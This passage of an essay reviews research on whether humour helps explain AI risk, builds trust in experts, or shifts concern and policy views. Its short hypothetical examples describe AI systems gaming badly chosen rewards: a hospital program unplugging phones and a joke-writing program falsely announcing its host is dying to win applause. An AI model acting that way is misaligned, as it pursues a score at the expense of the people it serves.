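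The average also covers music, pictures and anecdotes, so an irrelevant joke could reduce learning by more or less than that. Sundararajan suggests, for instance, that a joke might offset some of the loss by calming students who are anxious about mathematics. Students in an experiment also generally have to sit through the lesson, whereas someone watching a video at home can leave. A joke that slightly reduces comprehension may be worth including if it keeps them watching until the explanation.

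Most of the studies used sessions of six to twelve minutes. Sundararajan considers this a limitation because school classes last much longer, but many online explainers are about that length, so the evidence may apply better to a video about AI than to a school class. QIC-WD's *Seductive Details in Training* reports that seductive details do the most harm when learners know nothing about the subject, when the material is on paper, and when the details are static. A printed leaflet introducing AI risk to beginners, with an irrelevant cartoon robot in the margin, would meet all three conditions.

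Teachers often conclude that jokes should concern the subject of the lesson. The classroom successes support this, since the jokes told over a semester and the cartoons that helped after six weeks all illustrated concepts. Learning and the Brain's *Not All Jokes Are Created Equal* describes a study using a 17-minute classroom video, in which on-topic humour made the lesson seem more interesting and viewers feel more motivated. These results are again ratings, not measures of learning. The case for relevant over irrelevant humour therefore depends partly on combining two groups of studies, one in which relevant jokes sometimes help and another in which irrelevant additions usually hurt a little. Even relevant humour doesn't always help, since the humour was also relevant in the long study that found no relationship with final scores.

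The term "on-topic" can also be applied too loosely. The golf joke is about AI in a hospital, so a careless researcher might count it as relevant to a lesson on AI in hospitals. What matters seems to be whether the audience has to use the lesson's idea to get the joke. Many jokes about AI would fail this test, including most jokes in which a robot behaves like a grumpy employee.

### Stephen Colbert's super PAC

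A successful example from television suggests what better jokes might look like. In 2011 the comedian Stephen Colbert, who played a conservative pundit on *The Colbert Report*, set up a real super PAC on the programme, an American campaign group that may accept unlimited donations. Trevor Potter, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, advised him on air. Colbert then created a second organisation, a type of non-profit called a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, which could take anonymous donations and pass the money on to the super PAC. He had complained that such groups had unleashed a flood of untraceable money and that he felt like an idiot for not having one.

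Viewers had plenty to learn. In a Pew Research Center survey (2012), 40% of Americans correctly identified a super PAC, 46% didn't know what the term meant and 14% gave a wrong answer.

Hardy and three colleagues surveyed 1,232 adults by telephone in December 2012, shortly after the presidential election. According to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stephen Colbert’s Civics Lesson* (2014), watching Colbert's programme was associated with a greater increase in knowledge of these groups than any other news source in the analysis, including CNN, MSNBC, the broadcast networks' evening news and newspapers. Newspapers, talk radio and Fox News were also associated with greater knowledge, but less strongly. *Stephen Colbert’s Civic Lesson*, the article itself, reports that Colbert's viewers both felt better informed and knew more, whereas Ruth's thriller made its audience feel better informed without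 increasing their knowledge.

The researchers write as if the programme caused the learning, but they did not assign anyone to watch it. People who already followed campaign finance may have been more likely to choose a programme that joked about it, and to enjoy it enough to keep watching. Comparing Colbert's viewers with people who used other news sources doesn't fully solve this, since the audiences could still differ in how much campaign finance interested them.

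If the programme did teach its viewers, humour was only part of the reason. Hardy gave the continuing story as the first explanation and humour as the second. Viewers watched each organisation being created, and each episode continued from the last. The researchers compared the usual newspaper structure, which puts the most important news first, to "being told the punchline before the joke". The series also gave viewers many chances to learn the same rules, rather like the semester of classroom jokes. Colbert's jokes also depended on the rules, because the absurdity lay in what the law let him do.

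A comedian could do something similar with AI by training a joke-writing program on air and rewarding it for the volume of applause. After a few weeks, the program might falsely announce that the host was terminally ill, because the audience would clap for him. Viewers who understood why this happened would see how a score can leave out something that matters. Later episodes could show why the obvious fixes leave out something else.

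But satire does not always inform people better than the news does. In a 2008 study mentioned in the Annenberg release, *The Daily Show*, Jon Stewart's satirical news programme, was less effective than traditional news at informing viewers about how Supreme Court justices are nominated. Hardy and his colleagues think Colbert did better because he took part in the events and built a story around them. This is plausible, but the two studies also differed in subject, methods and comedian, so comparing them can't show that the story made the difference.

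### One funny item against one serious item

The same problem affects much of the experimental research. Of the 47 articles on humour in the media that Miczo and Zhao reviewed, 26 (55%) simply compared humorous content with a serious version or something else non-humorous. Miczo and Zhao argue that researchers can learn little from such designs about why humour has an effect, and that the results are hard to generalise.

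Suppose an experimenter shows half the participants a Colbert clip about campaign finance and the other half a news report, and the Colbert group scores higher. The jokes may have caused this, but so may a clearer script, a better example or a more likeable presenter. Recruiting 2,000 people instead of 200 would measure the difference between these two clips more precisely, but the study would still test only one comic clip. To learn about humour in general, researchers would need many explanations, each in a funny and a serious version that differed in as little else as possible. Frank and colleagues' matched tweets kept the information more alike than most studies do, but their experiment covered only one topic.

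A meta-analysis reduces the problem, because the quirks of one clip matter less when dozens of studies are combined. But it can't remove a bias that the studies share. If experimenters usually pick the best comedy they can find and write the serious version themselves, comedy will have an unfair advantage in most studies.

Removing the jokes to make a serious version for comparison can also make that version worse. Miczo and Zhao give the example of a sitcom with its humour cut out. Viewers expect a sitcom to be funny, so they may react to the missing jokes. If they then learned less, an experimenter might conclude that the original jokes had improved learning, when disappointment with the edited version had reduced it.

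Researchers also rarely find out whether the audience understood the joke. Miczo and Zhao distinguish between recognising that something is a joke, understanding it, appreciating it and agreeing with its point. Thirty-five of the 47 articles measured how funny people found the material, but only one measured whether they understood the humour. People can laugh at a joke they don't understand because everybody else is laughing. If someone laughs and then fails a comprehension test, the experimenter can't tell whether she missed the point of the joke or understood it and learned nothing from it. In the 34 experiments examined for the earlier version of Miczo and Zhao's review, most outcomes concerned attitudes or feelings, and few concerned knowledge.

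### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have tested what people understand about AI risk after a humorous message. Frank and colleagues came closest with cartoons about self-driving cars, but they asked what people thought of the scientist and the conversation, not what they had learned. Anyone who claims that comedy teaches the public about AI risk, or confuses them, is extrapolating from studies about other topics: campaign finance, statistics lectures and lightning.

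If the extrapolation holds, people who heard the phone joke within an explanation of the wrong-goal problem should score about as well as people who read the explanation without it, and people who heard the golf joke should score slightly worse. The phone-joke group might score highest after six weeks, though the evidence for that is thinner. An experimenter could test this cheaply, using a dozen jokes of each type so that the result did not depend on a single joke. The test questions would have to use a setting other than the hospital, such as the customer-service chatbot, and the experimenter should also ask people to explain the joke.

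## Does joking make an expert on AI more trusted or less?

An expert who jokes about AI may come across as more human, or as someone who doesn't take the subject seriously. Only one large experiment, Frank and colleagues' study of cartoons, appears to have tested this with jokes about AI. The published figures suggest that, on average, the jokes made almost no difference to trust, although press releases and news reports presented the study as evidence that jokes make scientists more trusted.

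### Dr Jamie Devon and the self-driving cars

Frank and colleagues gave their fictional scientist a gender-neutral name, Dr Jamie Devon. Each participant saw a screenshot of a Twitter conversation that Devon had started with a drawing of two self-driving cars. The University of Georgia's *Using humor in communication helps scientists connect, build trust* describes the four versions. The serious one gave facts about the technology. The satirical one described two cars adjusting to each other without a problem unless "the slab of meat inside interferes with its A.I. mode". In the anthropomorphic version the cars recited the facts, and in the combined version they told the joke. Two invented users replied underneath with the worry that AI will take people's jobs.

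The 2,212 participants were American adults from online panels, chosen to resemble the national population. The researchers also varied the number of likes and retweets shown on the post, which had no detectable effect on anything they measured.

The study measured how warm and friendly Devon seemed (likability) and how acceptable the Twitter conversation seemed as a source of science information (legitimacy). Reporters later summarised these two measures as trust. On seven-point scales, likability averaged 4.80 and legitimacy 3.39, so people somewhat liked Devon but leaned towards rejecting the conversation as a source. Neither measure assessed Devon's honesty or knowledge of AI, and the legitimacy questions covered the strangers' replies as well as the scientist's post.

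The jokes were not very funny. The funniest cartoon scored about 4.8 out of 7 for amusement, compared with about 4.3 for the serious post, which contained no joke.

### What the figures show

Participants who rated the post one point funnier tended to rate Devon, the scientist, 0.48 points more likable and the conversation 0.46 points more legitimate. The press reports relied on this link. *Can a Joke Make Science More Trustworthy?* (2025), from JCOM, the journal that published the study, said that humour can make a scientist more likable and the information seem more reliable.

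The same analysis split the difference between each joke group and the serious group into two parts. The indirect effect is the part that runs through amusement. The combined cartoon was 0.53 points funnier than the serious post, and each point of amusement went with 0.48 points of likability, so its indirect effect on likability was 0.53 × 0.48, or about 0.25 points. The direct effect is the remainder, which compares people who saw a joke with people who found the serious post equally funny. All six direct effects were negative, meaning that the joke groups gave lower ratings at the same level of amusement, though satire's effect on legitimacy did not meet the strict threshold that the researchers had set for ruling out chance.

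The two parts add up to the total effect, which is roughly the difference between the groups' average ratings. The table shows these totals, calculated from Frank and colleagues' published estimates.

| Version | Extra amusement | Likability: indirect | Likability: direct | Likability: total | Legitimacy: indirect | Legitimacy: direct | Legitimacy: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic | 0.32 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 | +0.15 | −0.32 | −0.17 |
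| Satirical | 0.32 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.04 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Combined | 0.53 | +0.25 | −0.32 | −0.07 | +0.24 | −0.33 | −0.09 |

Every total is slightly below zero. With about 550 people in each group, even the largest, 0.17 of a point, could easily be due to chance. A scientist deciding whether to post a cartoon needs the total, because she can't control whether her audience will laugh at it.

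Frank and colleagues also tested the reverse order, in which a joke makes people like the scientist and liking the scientist makes the post seem funnier. They found no effect and took this as support for their account. But the reversed analysis starts with the joke's total effect on likability or legitimacy. If that effect is close to zero, the analysis will show nothing, even if people find jokes funnier when they like the person telling them. The result is better evidence that the jokes did not change Devon's average likability or legitimacy than it is for their account.

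### Why amused people might like the scientist anyway

A joke could produce the same pattern without making the speaker more likable. Imagine an experiment in which half the participants are cheerful and half are sour. After reading a serious post, the cheerful people rate its funniness at 5 and the scientist's likability at 6, while the sour people give ratings of 3 and 4. Adding a joke raises everyone's funniness rating by one point but leaves their likability ratings unchanged.

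In both groups, people who were two points more amused liked the scientist two points more. A mediation analysis would therefore estimate that the joke raises liking by one point through amusement and lowers it by one point directly, because the two effects must add up to the true total effect, which is zero. Both estimates would come from the difference between cheerful and sour people, who would have differed in how much they liked the scientist even without the joke.

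Something like this may have happened with Devon, since people who give high ratings on one scale often give high ratings on the next. People who were enthusiastic about self-driving cars might also have enjoyed the cartoon and come to like the person who shared it.

Frank has another explanation. In Discover Magazine's *Adding a Spark of Humor to Science Communication May Build Trust*, she says that humour can help scientists, "but only if people think they're funny". On this account, the cartoons won over the people they amused and put off about as many others. The data fit either explanation. To test which is right, an experimenter could write strong and weak jokes that make the same point, have a separate group rate how funny they are, and then randomly assign participants to see one kind or the other.

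The experiment also predates ChatGPT by two years and did not measure concern. It tested one mild joke about cars, a much lighter subject than extinction.

### Atoms and stand-up comedy

Dr Devon had also appeared in an earlier experiment. In October 2018, Yeo, Cacciatore and colleagues tested a pun about atoms on 1,524 Americans, which they reported in *Following Science on Social Media*. In the pun, one atom says it has lost an electron, another asks whether it is sure, and the first replies that it is positive. Some participants saw the pun, some saw atoms with faces and arms, some saw both, and a control group saw a plain science fact.

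The pun and faces together raised amusement by 1.68 points, about three times as much as the combined cartoon about cars did. People who were more amused again liked Devon more, by 0.40 points per point of amusement, and said they were keener to follow science on social media. This link has the same weakness as the later one.

The pun also amused people more if they knew more science. Its effect on amusement grew by about 0.2 points for each question they had answered correctly in a seven-question science quiz. The faces raised amusement equally whatever people's scores. If goodwill depends on amusement, jokes about how AI works will earn goodwill mostly from people who already know the subject.

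Frank and colleagues also describe an earlier study of scientists performing stand-up comedy, in which how valid people thought the information was depended on how amused they were and how expert they thought the scientist was. Frank and colleagues point out that someone has usually vetted a comedian before booking her, whereas anyone can post on Twitter. A comedy audience also expects jokes, so a joke is unlikely to make it doubt that the speaker should be there.

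### When jokes cost trust

A newer experiment found that joking clearly reduced trust. Essary, Lu and Cushing (2026), in *When government science organizations violate expectations*, tested posts from an invented Department of Wildlife Conservation on 798 Americans. The posts were about climate change, wildfires or getting too close to wild animals. The funny version had two posts. The first joked about the reader doing something bad for wildlife, with emojis showing an animal looking on in shock, and the second gave the facts. The serious version was the second post alone, so both versions contained the same facts.

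People who saw the joke rated the department 0.35 points less trustworthy and 0.37 points less expert on seven-point scales (d of about 0.25 for each). The joke did not change how much they liked the department. Because people were randomly assigned to see the joke or not, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between laughing at a joke and liking its source.

In a pilot study with 602 other people, the posts with jokes scored 1.44 points higher for amusement than the serious ones, a large difference. Funnier jokes seem to have reduced trust less. Essary and colleagues' estimates imply that trust fell by about 0.5 points for the climate joke, which had added the least amusement in the pilot, 0.3 for the wildfire joke, and just over 0.1 for the wild animal joke, which had added the most. But three jokes are too few to establish a rule, and climate change is also the most politically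 divisive of the topics.

Essary and colleagues attribute the loss of trust to surprise. People expect a government agency to sound formal, and many disliked it when this one didn't. The explanation is plausible, but their measure of surprise included a question about whether the post was appropriate for a government science organisation. Someone who had lost trust in the agency for another reason might well have called the post inappropriate.

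Eisend's 2009 meta-analysis of humour in advertising, which combined 369 correlations, found a similar pattern. Humour attracted attention, made people like the advertisement and, to a lesser extent, the brand, and increased their intention to buy. But it made the source less credible, and there was no evidence that it made people like the advertiser.

Marketing Week's *Laughing all the way to the bank* calls the credibility finding less robust than the others because it was significant only at the 95% level. If humour had no effect on credibility, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about one time in 20, so a meta-analysis that tests many outcomes will sometimes produce one. Audiences also know that an advertiser wants their money, so the finding may apply better to an AI company joking about the dangers of its own product than to a university scientist.

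The results of these studies are more consistent than their headlines suggest. People who saw jokes did not like Devon, the wildlife department or advertisers detectably more than people who didn't. Credibility fell in the advertising and wildlife research and did not detectably change in the AI experiment. The encouraging results come mainly from comparing people who laughed with people who didn't.

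### The tone of the joke and the person telling it

Gentle jokes, as well as harsh ones, may make an expert less trusted. Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, played 723 people an audio clip of a scientist discussing enhanced geothermal systems, a renewable energy technology. The scientist used gentle satire, harsh satire or none. Listeners found both kinds of satire more aggressive than the version without satire, and those who perceived more aggression trusted the scientist less.

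Professional science comedy writers wrote the jokes, so amateur writing is unlikely to explain the findings. In the University of Utah's *New Study Explores How Satirical Humor Affects Trust in Scientists*, Yeo calls the findings "somewhat unexpected". However, people who already distrusted the scientist may have been more inclined to find the satire hostile.

This complicates Frank and colleagues' decision to use only gentle satire to avoid a backlash. Their cartoon was mild, but it called the passenger a slab of meat, and most readers are passengers. Essary and colleagues advise organisations to avoid mocking groups that viewers may belong to. That advice is hard to follow with AI, because many jokes about AI are really about how slow, gullible or replaceable people are. A joke about a badly chosen reward can make fun of the reward instead.

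The speaker's reputation probably matters too. Devon and the wildlife department were invented, so nobody had a reason to trust or distrust them before the joke. People might forgive an admired scientist for a bad joke, but an executive they already suspect of recklessness might seem to be laughing off the danger. Both are guesses, because these experiments didn't vary the speaker's reputation.

The AI study also cannot show whether audiences judge women who joke more harshly than men. The researchers deliberately gave Devon a gender-ambiguous name, which kept gender from affecting the comparison but also prevented them from studying it. RealKM (2025), a website that discussed the study, advises scientists to consider who is making the joke as well as what the joke is. Yeo and four colleagues were more optimistic in a 2022 article, whose title says that humour can make communicators seem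 more effective regardless of race, gender and expertise, "if you are funny enough". But audiences decide who is funny, and they may set a higher bar for some speakers than for others. An experimenter could test this by giving the same AI joke to a Dr James Devon and a Dr Jane Devon and comparing ratings of the joke and the scientist.

### Funny people who don't know the subject

Frank and colleagues also warn that a funny enough communicator could gain a hearing in debates where "their knowledge is lacking". The study's participants knew almost nothing about Devon except the title "Dr" and the fact that a scientist had started the conversation. Yet the people who laughed were more willing to accept a cartoon and a few playful replies as a legitimate source of science information. The researchers ask whether dishonest people could build a following this way and use it against science.

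Frank told the University of Georgia that humour is "a double-edged sword", because a joke can take the place of a fact when a claim is untrue. The university made the stronger claim that people took whatever the scientist posted as fact, but the study did not measure this.

The warning and the good news both depend on amusement making a speaker seem more legitimate, so the same doubts apply to both. If the cartoons didn't raise Devon's standing on average, they would not have raised an impostor's either. But one mild cartoon is a poor guide to what a gifted comedian could do with a weekly programme and a loyal audience. Few people can check a claim about how AI systems behave, and a viewer who has laughed with someone for months may not think to ask how much that person knows about AI.

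## Does humour change how worried people are, or what they want done?

An audience can enjoy and trust a comedian without becoming more worried about AI. Most campaigners also want people to take a danger more seriously or support action on it. In experiments on other subjects, humour has persuaded people a little on average, and it has had a larger effect on what they know than on what they intend to do.

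### Arguing back and shrugging off

When people hear a claim they dislike, they usually argue with it in their heads, which psychologists call counterarguing. Someone told that AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives may think that the companies test their products, or that people once said the same about electricity. A joke can reduce counterarguing because a listener who is working out what is funny has less attention for objections. If she likes the comedian, she may also be less inclined to look for them.

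But people also take a joke as a sign that the speaker isn't making a serious claim. A listener can understand the message, laugh, and still decide that it needn't affect her opinion because it was just a joke. This is called message discounting, and Burgers and Brugman reported in *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* that satirical news produces more of it than regular news does.

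In an experiment that communication researchers published in 2007, 212 American undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier tended to like Maher more, read more closely and argue back less, but they were also more likely to discount what he said. The researchers concluded that people may process a joke carefully and uncritically but still treat it as irrelevant to their beliefs.

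Maher's monologues, like the sitcom, were hard to turn into serious versions for a fair comparison. In one monologue, Maher argued that gun policy should cover only the guns that existed when America's founders were alive, which were muskets. A serious text proposing a right to carry muskets would have seemed ludicrous, and adding better arguments would have changed the content. Some jokes about AI would raise the same problem, such as a comedian's proposal to give a company's chatbot a seat on the board, made to raise a point about who is in charge.

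Another researcher ran four studies of advertisements for social causes and found that humour trivialised their serious messages but also had effects that made them more persuasive. Whether humour helps a particular advertisement depends on which effect is larger.

For AI, this balance may be worse than it was for older causes. Preventing counterarguments is useful mainly with people who disagree, and most American adults already have some concern that AI could threaten human survival. They have few objections to the general claim, but a joke can still make them take the risk less seriously. A joke would have more objections to suppress if it supported a specific proposal, such as a pause in development, because many worried people would argue with that.

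### Does the joke work later?

The researchers who studied Maher's monologues suggested that discounting might wear off. For example, a viewer might hear a comedian claim that a company released a chatbot it knew was dangerous, and dismiss it as part of the act. Weeks later, she remembers the claim but not why she dismissed it, so it starts to influence her. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect.

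Their second experiment gave 204 undergraduates one of four versions of a message about medical research, based on a routine by the comedian Chris Rock. The versions differed in how funny they were and whether they were attributed to Rock. Students read the funny and serious versions in about the same depth but discounted the funny ones more. The funny text was no more persuasive than the serious one at first, but after one week it showed a sleeper effect, meaning that its influence had grown over time.

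When the effect of a serious message fades, the change can be mistaken for a sleeper effect of a humorous one. Suppose people rate the danger of AI at 4.0 out of 7 after a comedy show and at 4.6 after a serious talk. If the comedy audience's rating rises to 4.4 a week later, the show may have had a delayed effect. If it stays at 4.0 and the talk audience's rating falls to 4.0, the gap has closed only because the talk's effect wore off. An experiment also needs a group that saw neither, to account for the effect of that week's news.

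Another reason to doubt the explanation is that people most easily forget why they dismissed a claim when the reason came separately, as when they read a leaflet and then learn that a lobby group wrote it. With a joke, the claim and the reason for dismissing it arrive together, so anyone who remembers that the hospital program unplugged the phones probably remembers it as a joke. The students' recall was also about 62% for the humorous versions of Rock's message, compared with about 39% for the serious ones. A message that people remember better may keep its influence longer whether or not they stop discounting it.

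*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) later combined 89 studies of humour and persuasion and did not find the sleeper effect that the theory predicts. The effect could still exist, because an average could hide it if it depends on the type of joke. But one experiment with about 200 students is weak evidence on which to base a campaign. If a comedy about AI doesn't change opinions at the time, its makers have no good reason to expect a change a month later.

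### Small effects on average

Walter and colleagues' meta-analysis is the broadest test of whether humour persuades, and it reports several outcomes separately. The first column of figures in the table gives the correlation for each outcome. The other columns convert that correlation into d and into the share of the comparison group that an average person in the humour group would outscore, assuming two equal groups and bell-shaped scores.

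| Outcome | r | Approximate d | Share of comparison group outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | .13 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Knowledge | .23 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Attitudes | .12 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Intention to act | .09 | 0.18 | 57% |

If humour had no effect, every figure in the last column would be 50%. Suppose people's ratings of their worry about AI have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale. An effect on worry as large as the one on attitudes would then raise Ruth's rating from 3 to about 3.6, whereas her thriller raised it to 8.

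Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022) note in *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals* that the meta-analysis found no effect of humour on actual behaviour. They also note that parody, the comic imitation of a familiar style or genre, was the only type of humour to affect attitudes (r = .22) and intentions (r = .14). Nobody has established why, but the parodies may simply have had better production or more likeable performers than the other material.

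Burgers and Brugman found that satire taught people no more than regular news did. For someone choosing between a funny explanation of AI risk and a serious one, that result is a better guide than the figure for knowledge. The figure looks more encouraging, but it is an average over 89 studies, which can mix comparisons with serious messages and comparisons with irrelevant ones. Burgers and Brugman kept the two apart.

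The amount of humour also matters. Walter and colleagues found an inverted U, in which persuasion rises as a message gets funnier and then falls. This could be because a few jokes hold people's attention, while too many leave them thinking about the jokes or convinced that the speaker mostly wants laughs. However, the curve comes from combining studies, and the funniest messages may have differed from the others in their subject or audience. Nor can a writer use it to work out how many jokes to put in a ten-minute talk about AI.

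Humour related to the subject was more effective with people who were already highly involved in it, so it is less suited to persuading people who are indifferent. For example, a joke about reward scores would work better on a software engineer who argues about AI than on someone who has never thought about it.

Nicholas Carcioppolo, who studies health persuasion, found that some groups of people were more open to persuasion through humour than others. University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) describes his two studies, a survey and an experiment with several types of humorous message. He identified the groups using latent profile analysis, which sorts people by their patterns of answers. A joke with a small average effect could therefore work well on some people and have no effect, or a harmful one, on others. His groups come from work on persuasion in general,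 so nobody yet knows which of them contain the people who are undecided about AI.

### Gentle satire, harsh satire and anger

*From Punchlines to Punches* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 7,469 participants, does not support the idea that political satire is generally a better way to persuade, although satirists often hope to make people angry enough to demand change. The meta-analysis was designed to compare gentle (Horatian) with harsh (Juvenalian) satire, because there are reasons to expect them to work differently.

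LaMarre, Landreville, Young and Gilkerson tested one such reason in two studies, the first with specially made cartoons and the second with clips from *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report*. They proposed that gentle satire makes people more likely to discount the message, whereas harsh satire takes more effort to follow and leaves them less able to argue back. The type of satire affected how people processed the message, which in turn affected how closely they scrutinised its argument. A communicator who wants people to examine a claim about AI carefully might see reduced scrutiny as a drawback, even if it makes them easier to persuade.

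In another pair of experiments, people judged gentle satire to be a weaker message than a traditional opinion column and thought it would influence them less. They recognised that both gentle and harsh satire were meant to persuade them. But people are unreliable judges of what influences them, so these ratings are better evidence of whether they discount a message than of whether it persuades them.

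*Kimmel on Climate* provides a more direct test of anger. Skurka, Niederdeppe and Nabi edited a climate change segment from Jimmy Kimmel's late-night programme into four versions, with both jokes and indignation, only the jokes, only the indignation, or neither. Young American adults each watched one version, and a control group saw something else. The researchers concluded that a late-night host can affect young adults' perception of climate risk and their intentions, but only under certain conditions. According to Inverse's *Dark comedy*, more than 1,200 people took part, and the version with only the jokes made viewers less angry about climate change.

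That could matter for campaigners who, like Trippenbach and colleagues, are counting on anger about AI's familiar harms. A good-natured sketch about a clueless technology executive might reduce the anger that a campaign needs. Adding indignation may preserve that anger but make the speaker less trusted, as listeners in the geothermal energy experiment trusted a scientist less when they heard aggression in her satire. This loss of trust may matter less for a comedian with no reputation for expertise than for a scientist.

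The target of a joke also matters. Skurka, Eng and Oliver warn that climate comedy has often mocked conservatives or sceptics, which can make them defensive. The targets of AI jokes are less predictable so far, but Democrats are already more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. If comedians start to treat enthusiasm for AI as a Republican failing, they may struggle to reach the people they most want to persuade.

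### Jokes against fear on climate change

Few experiments have directly compared humour with a frightening message about the same danger. *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* (Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2018) did so for climate change, randomly assigning young adults to a frightening, funny or informational video on the subject, or to an unrelated control video. NetNewsLedger's *Fear, Fun or Facts* explains that the climate videos were mock weather forecasts the researchers developed with Second City, a Chicago improvisation theatre. The funny one imitated the feel of Stephen Colbert's late-night show.

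Compared with the control video, both the frightening and the funny forecasts made people more willing to take part in climate activism. Only the frightening one directly raised their perception of the risk. The result appealed to communicators because it suggested that humour could get people to act without scaring them first.

*Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same videos, questions and design, a similar sample, and plans recorded in advance. Neither the frightening nor the funny video had the overall effects found in the original. This failure to replicate is more credible because the researchers who reported it had the most reason to want the first result to hold up.

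Humour's effect on perceived risk did depend on age again, and the funny forecast persuaded only participants aged 18 to 21.9. Because this one finding recurred, FORRT, which catalogues replications, records the outcome as mixed. The exact cut-off comes from the statistical analysis and does not mean that people change at 22. Both experiments used the same funny video, so the age pattern may be specific to that video rather than true of humour in general. Younger participants may have been more comfortable with its late-night style, or had less settled views on the climate.

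Skurka and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may partly reflect how quickly social issues change. A video that once seemed new can add little to what people know a few years later, when news coverage and the control group's views have changed. AI is changing faster than climate politics did. An experimenter who tested a sketch about a runaway AI agent in early 2025 could easily get a different result in late 2026, after a summer of news reports about real ones. Neither result would be wrong, but a campaigner would have to consider whether the older one still applied.

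### The sinkhole that boasted

Skurka, Eng and Oliver tested whether humour would work on adults of all ages, and compared it with awe instead of fear. They recruited 1,507 Americans, with roughly equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. Some watched a little over a minute of waterfalls, mountains and night skies set to uplifting music. Others saw the same footage with a comic voice-over instead of music, spoken either by a quirky documentary-maker or by the landscape itself, including a sinkhole that boasted about being dangerous. A control group watched travel tips or factory footage.

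People who saw the parodies were slightly more certain than the control group that climate change is happening, and they rated its risks slightly higher. Based on the published estimates, the differences were about 0.2 points for belief and 0.25 for risk on seven-point scales. The parodies did not reliably change people's support for climate policies, willingness to take part in activism or plans to cut their own pollution.

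Even the small effects on belief and perceived risk may not have come from the jokes. The comic videos also had beautiful scenery and closing text asking viewers to act on climate change or air pollution, and the control videos had neither. Comparing the comic videos with the awe videos is a better test of humour, because both used the same footage and almost the same closing text. People who saw the awe videos, which had music instead of jokes, were more supportive of climate policies by about 0.2 points and more willing to take part in activism by about 0.4. The two groups' ratings of the risk did not reliably differ.

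Viewers also found the parodies only slightly more amusing than the travel tips and factory footage, rating them 4.1 out of 7 compared with 3.7. Funnier parodies might have done more, as might jokes that said something about the climate, since people don't learn about greenhouse gases from a talking sinkhole.

The humour seemed to strengthen belief in climate change among Republicans but not reliably among the other two groups. This is encouraging for jokes that avoid politics, but the finding needs another test because the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance and perceived risk rose most clearly among Democrats, not Republicans.

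The researchers offered participants a link to learn more about protecting the environment, but only 23 clicked it, according to a footnote. That was too few to compare the groups. Participants had just rated their likelihood of activism at an average of 3.8 out of 7, yet most didn't click, so studies that measure only intentions probably make every type of message look more effective than it is.

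Skurka, Eng and Oliver suggest that scientific achievements could inspire awe, as natural sights like waterfalls do, so messages about AI might use it too. But that could easily backfire. A video that makes people marvel at what AI systems can do might increase their respect for the danger or their enthusiasm for the product, and the climate results don't show which.

### When the condition is severe

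Health campaigners have had to decide whether to joke about cancer, sexually transmitted infections and smoking. A systematic review of 62 experiments on humorous health messages, reported in 48 articles, cautions against humour when a condition is severe or puts people at high risk. This advice seems to rule out jokes about AI catastrophe, which could be as severe as human extinction.

The comparison is complicated because severity could make humour unwise for at least two reasons. One is that people with a serious illness may feel that a joke mocks them. A joke about human extinction can't hurt people in this way, because nobody is suffering from it. But a joke about a teenager's attachment to a chatbot could hurt people, including parents whose children have died, though most specialists would rank that harm far below extinction in scale. On this reasoning, the more familiar harms of AI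 call for more restraint than extinction does.

The second reason is that a joke makes the danger seem smaller. This may be a bigger problem for warnings about AI catastrophe than for warnings about disease. Patients know that their disease exists and can ask a doctor how dangerous it is. With AI, people are also trying to decide whether to take the warning seriously at all, and specialists disagree, so they may look to the speaker's manner for a clue. If she says that AI could kill everyone while doing a robot voice, they may reasonably suspect that she doesn't quite believe it.

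Health messages also usually ask people to do something themselves, such as book a test, and a joke may make that less embarrassing. The main responses to AI risk are laws, safety standards and decisions inside companies, and embarrassment doesn't stop people from supporting those. Humour could still help people who avoid the subject because it frightens them, but none of the AI experiments described so far tested this.

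A cautious communicator could follow the spirit of the health advice by joking about the causes of harm but not the harm itself. The program that unplugs the hospital's phones is funny because its reward was badly chosen. The communicator can joke about that, then say seriously what would happen to a patient who couldn't get through.

### Two different Colberts

Discounting and counterarguing both assume that people know what the satirist means, but often they don't. Colbert ridiculed conservative views by playing a pundit who stated them with a straight face. In a 2009 study of 332 people by LaMarre and two colleagues, liberals were more likely to say that Colbert was using satire and didn't mean what he said, while conservatives were more likely to say that he was only pretending to joke and meant it.

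The two groups found him about equally funny, so a researcher who measured only amusement would have concluded that the comedy worked the same way for everyone, even though part of the audience took the opposite message from it. This is a stronger reason to check whether people understood a joke than the possibility that a few missed the punchline.

The study compared people who were already liberal or conservative, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the result. It also did not show that misreading Colbert made conservatives more conservative. The result is consistent with the knowledge gains that Hardy and colleagues found among his viewers, because a conservative who thought Colbert sincerely admired super PACs could still have learned how one works.

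Audiences could make the same mistake with deadpan satire about AI. A comedian might play a chief executive who announces that his company will remove all human checks because customers find them slow. Someone who fears AI would take this as an attack on recklessness. An enthusiast might think the comedian was mocking people who imagine executives talk like that, or might find the plan sensible. The comedian could drop the character at the end and state the point, but that would weaken the joke.

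### The Replacement.AI billboards

In 2025, satirists put up billboards for Replacement.AI, a fake company whose pitch was that humans were no longer necessary. They were mocking firms that talk about replacing workers while treating the people affected as an inconvenience. It is not well established who the satirists were. The billboards drew attention from the press and online, and some readers thought the company was real.

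Those readers made an understandable mistake. Satire depends on exaggeration, which people can recognise only if they know roughly what the truth looks like. Artisan, a real San Francisco start-up, had already put up billboards telling businesses to stop hiring humans, so anyone who had seen them had some reason to think that another company had gone slightly further.

A reader who thought Replacement.AI was a real company might well have become more worried about AI, and a survey would have counted her as persuaded. But she would have been worried partly about a company that did not exist. If she later found out, she might have felt tricked and become more suspicious of other warnings. A reader who got the joke would have understood that the satirists disapproved of the industry, but she would not have learned from the slogan how AI might replace people, or how soon.

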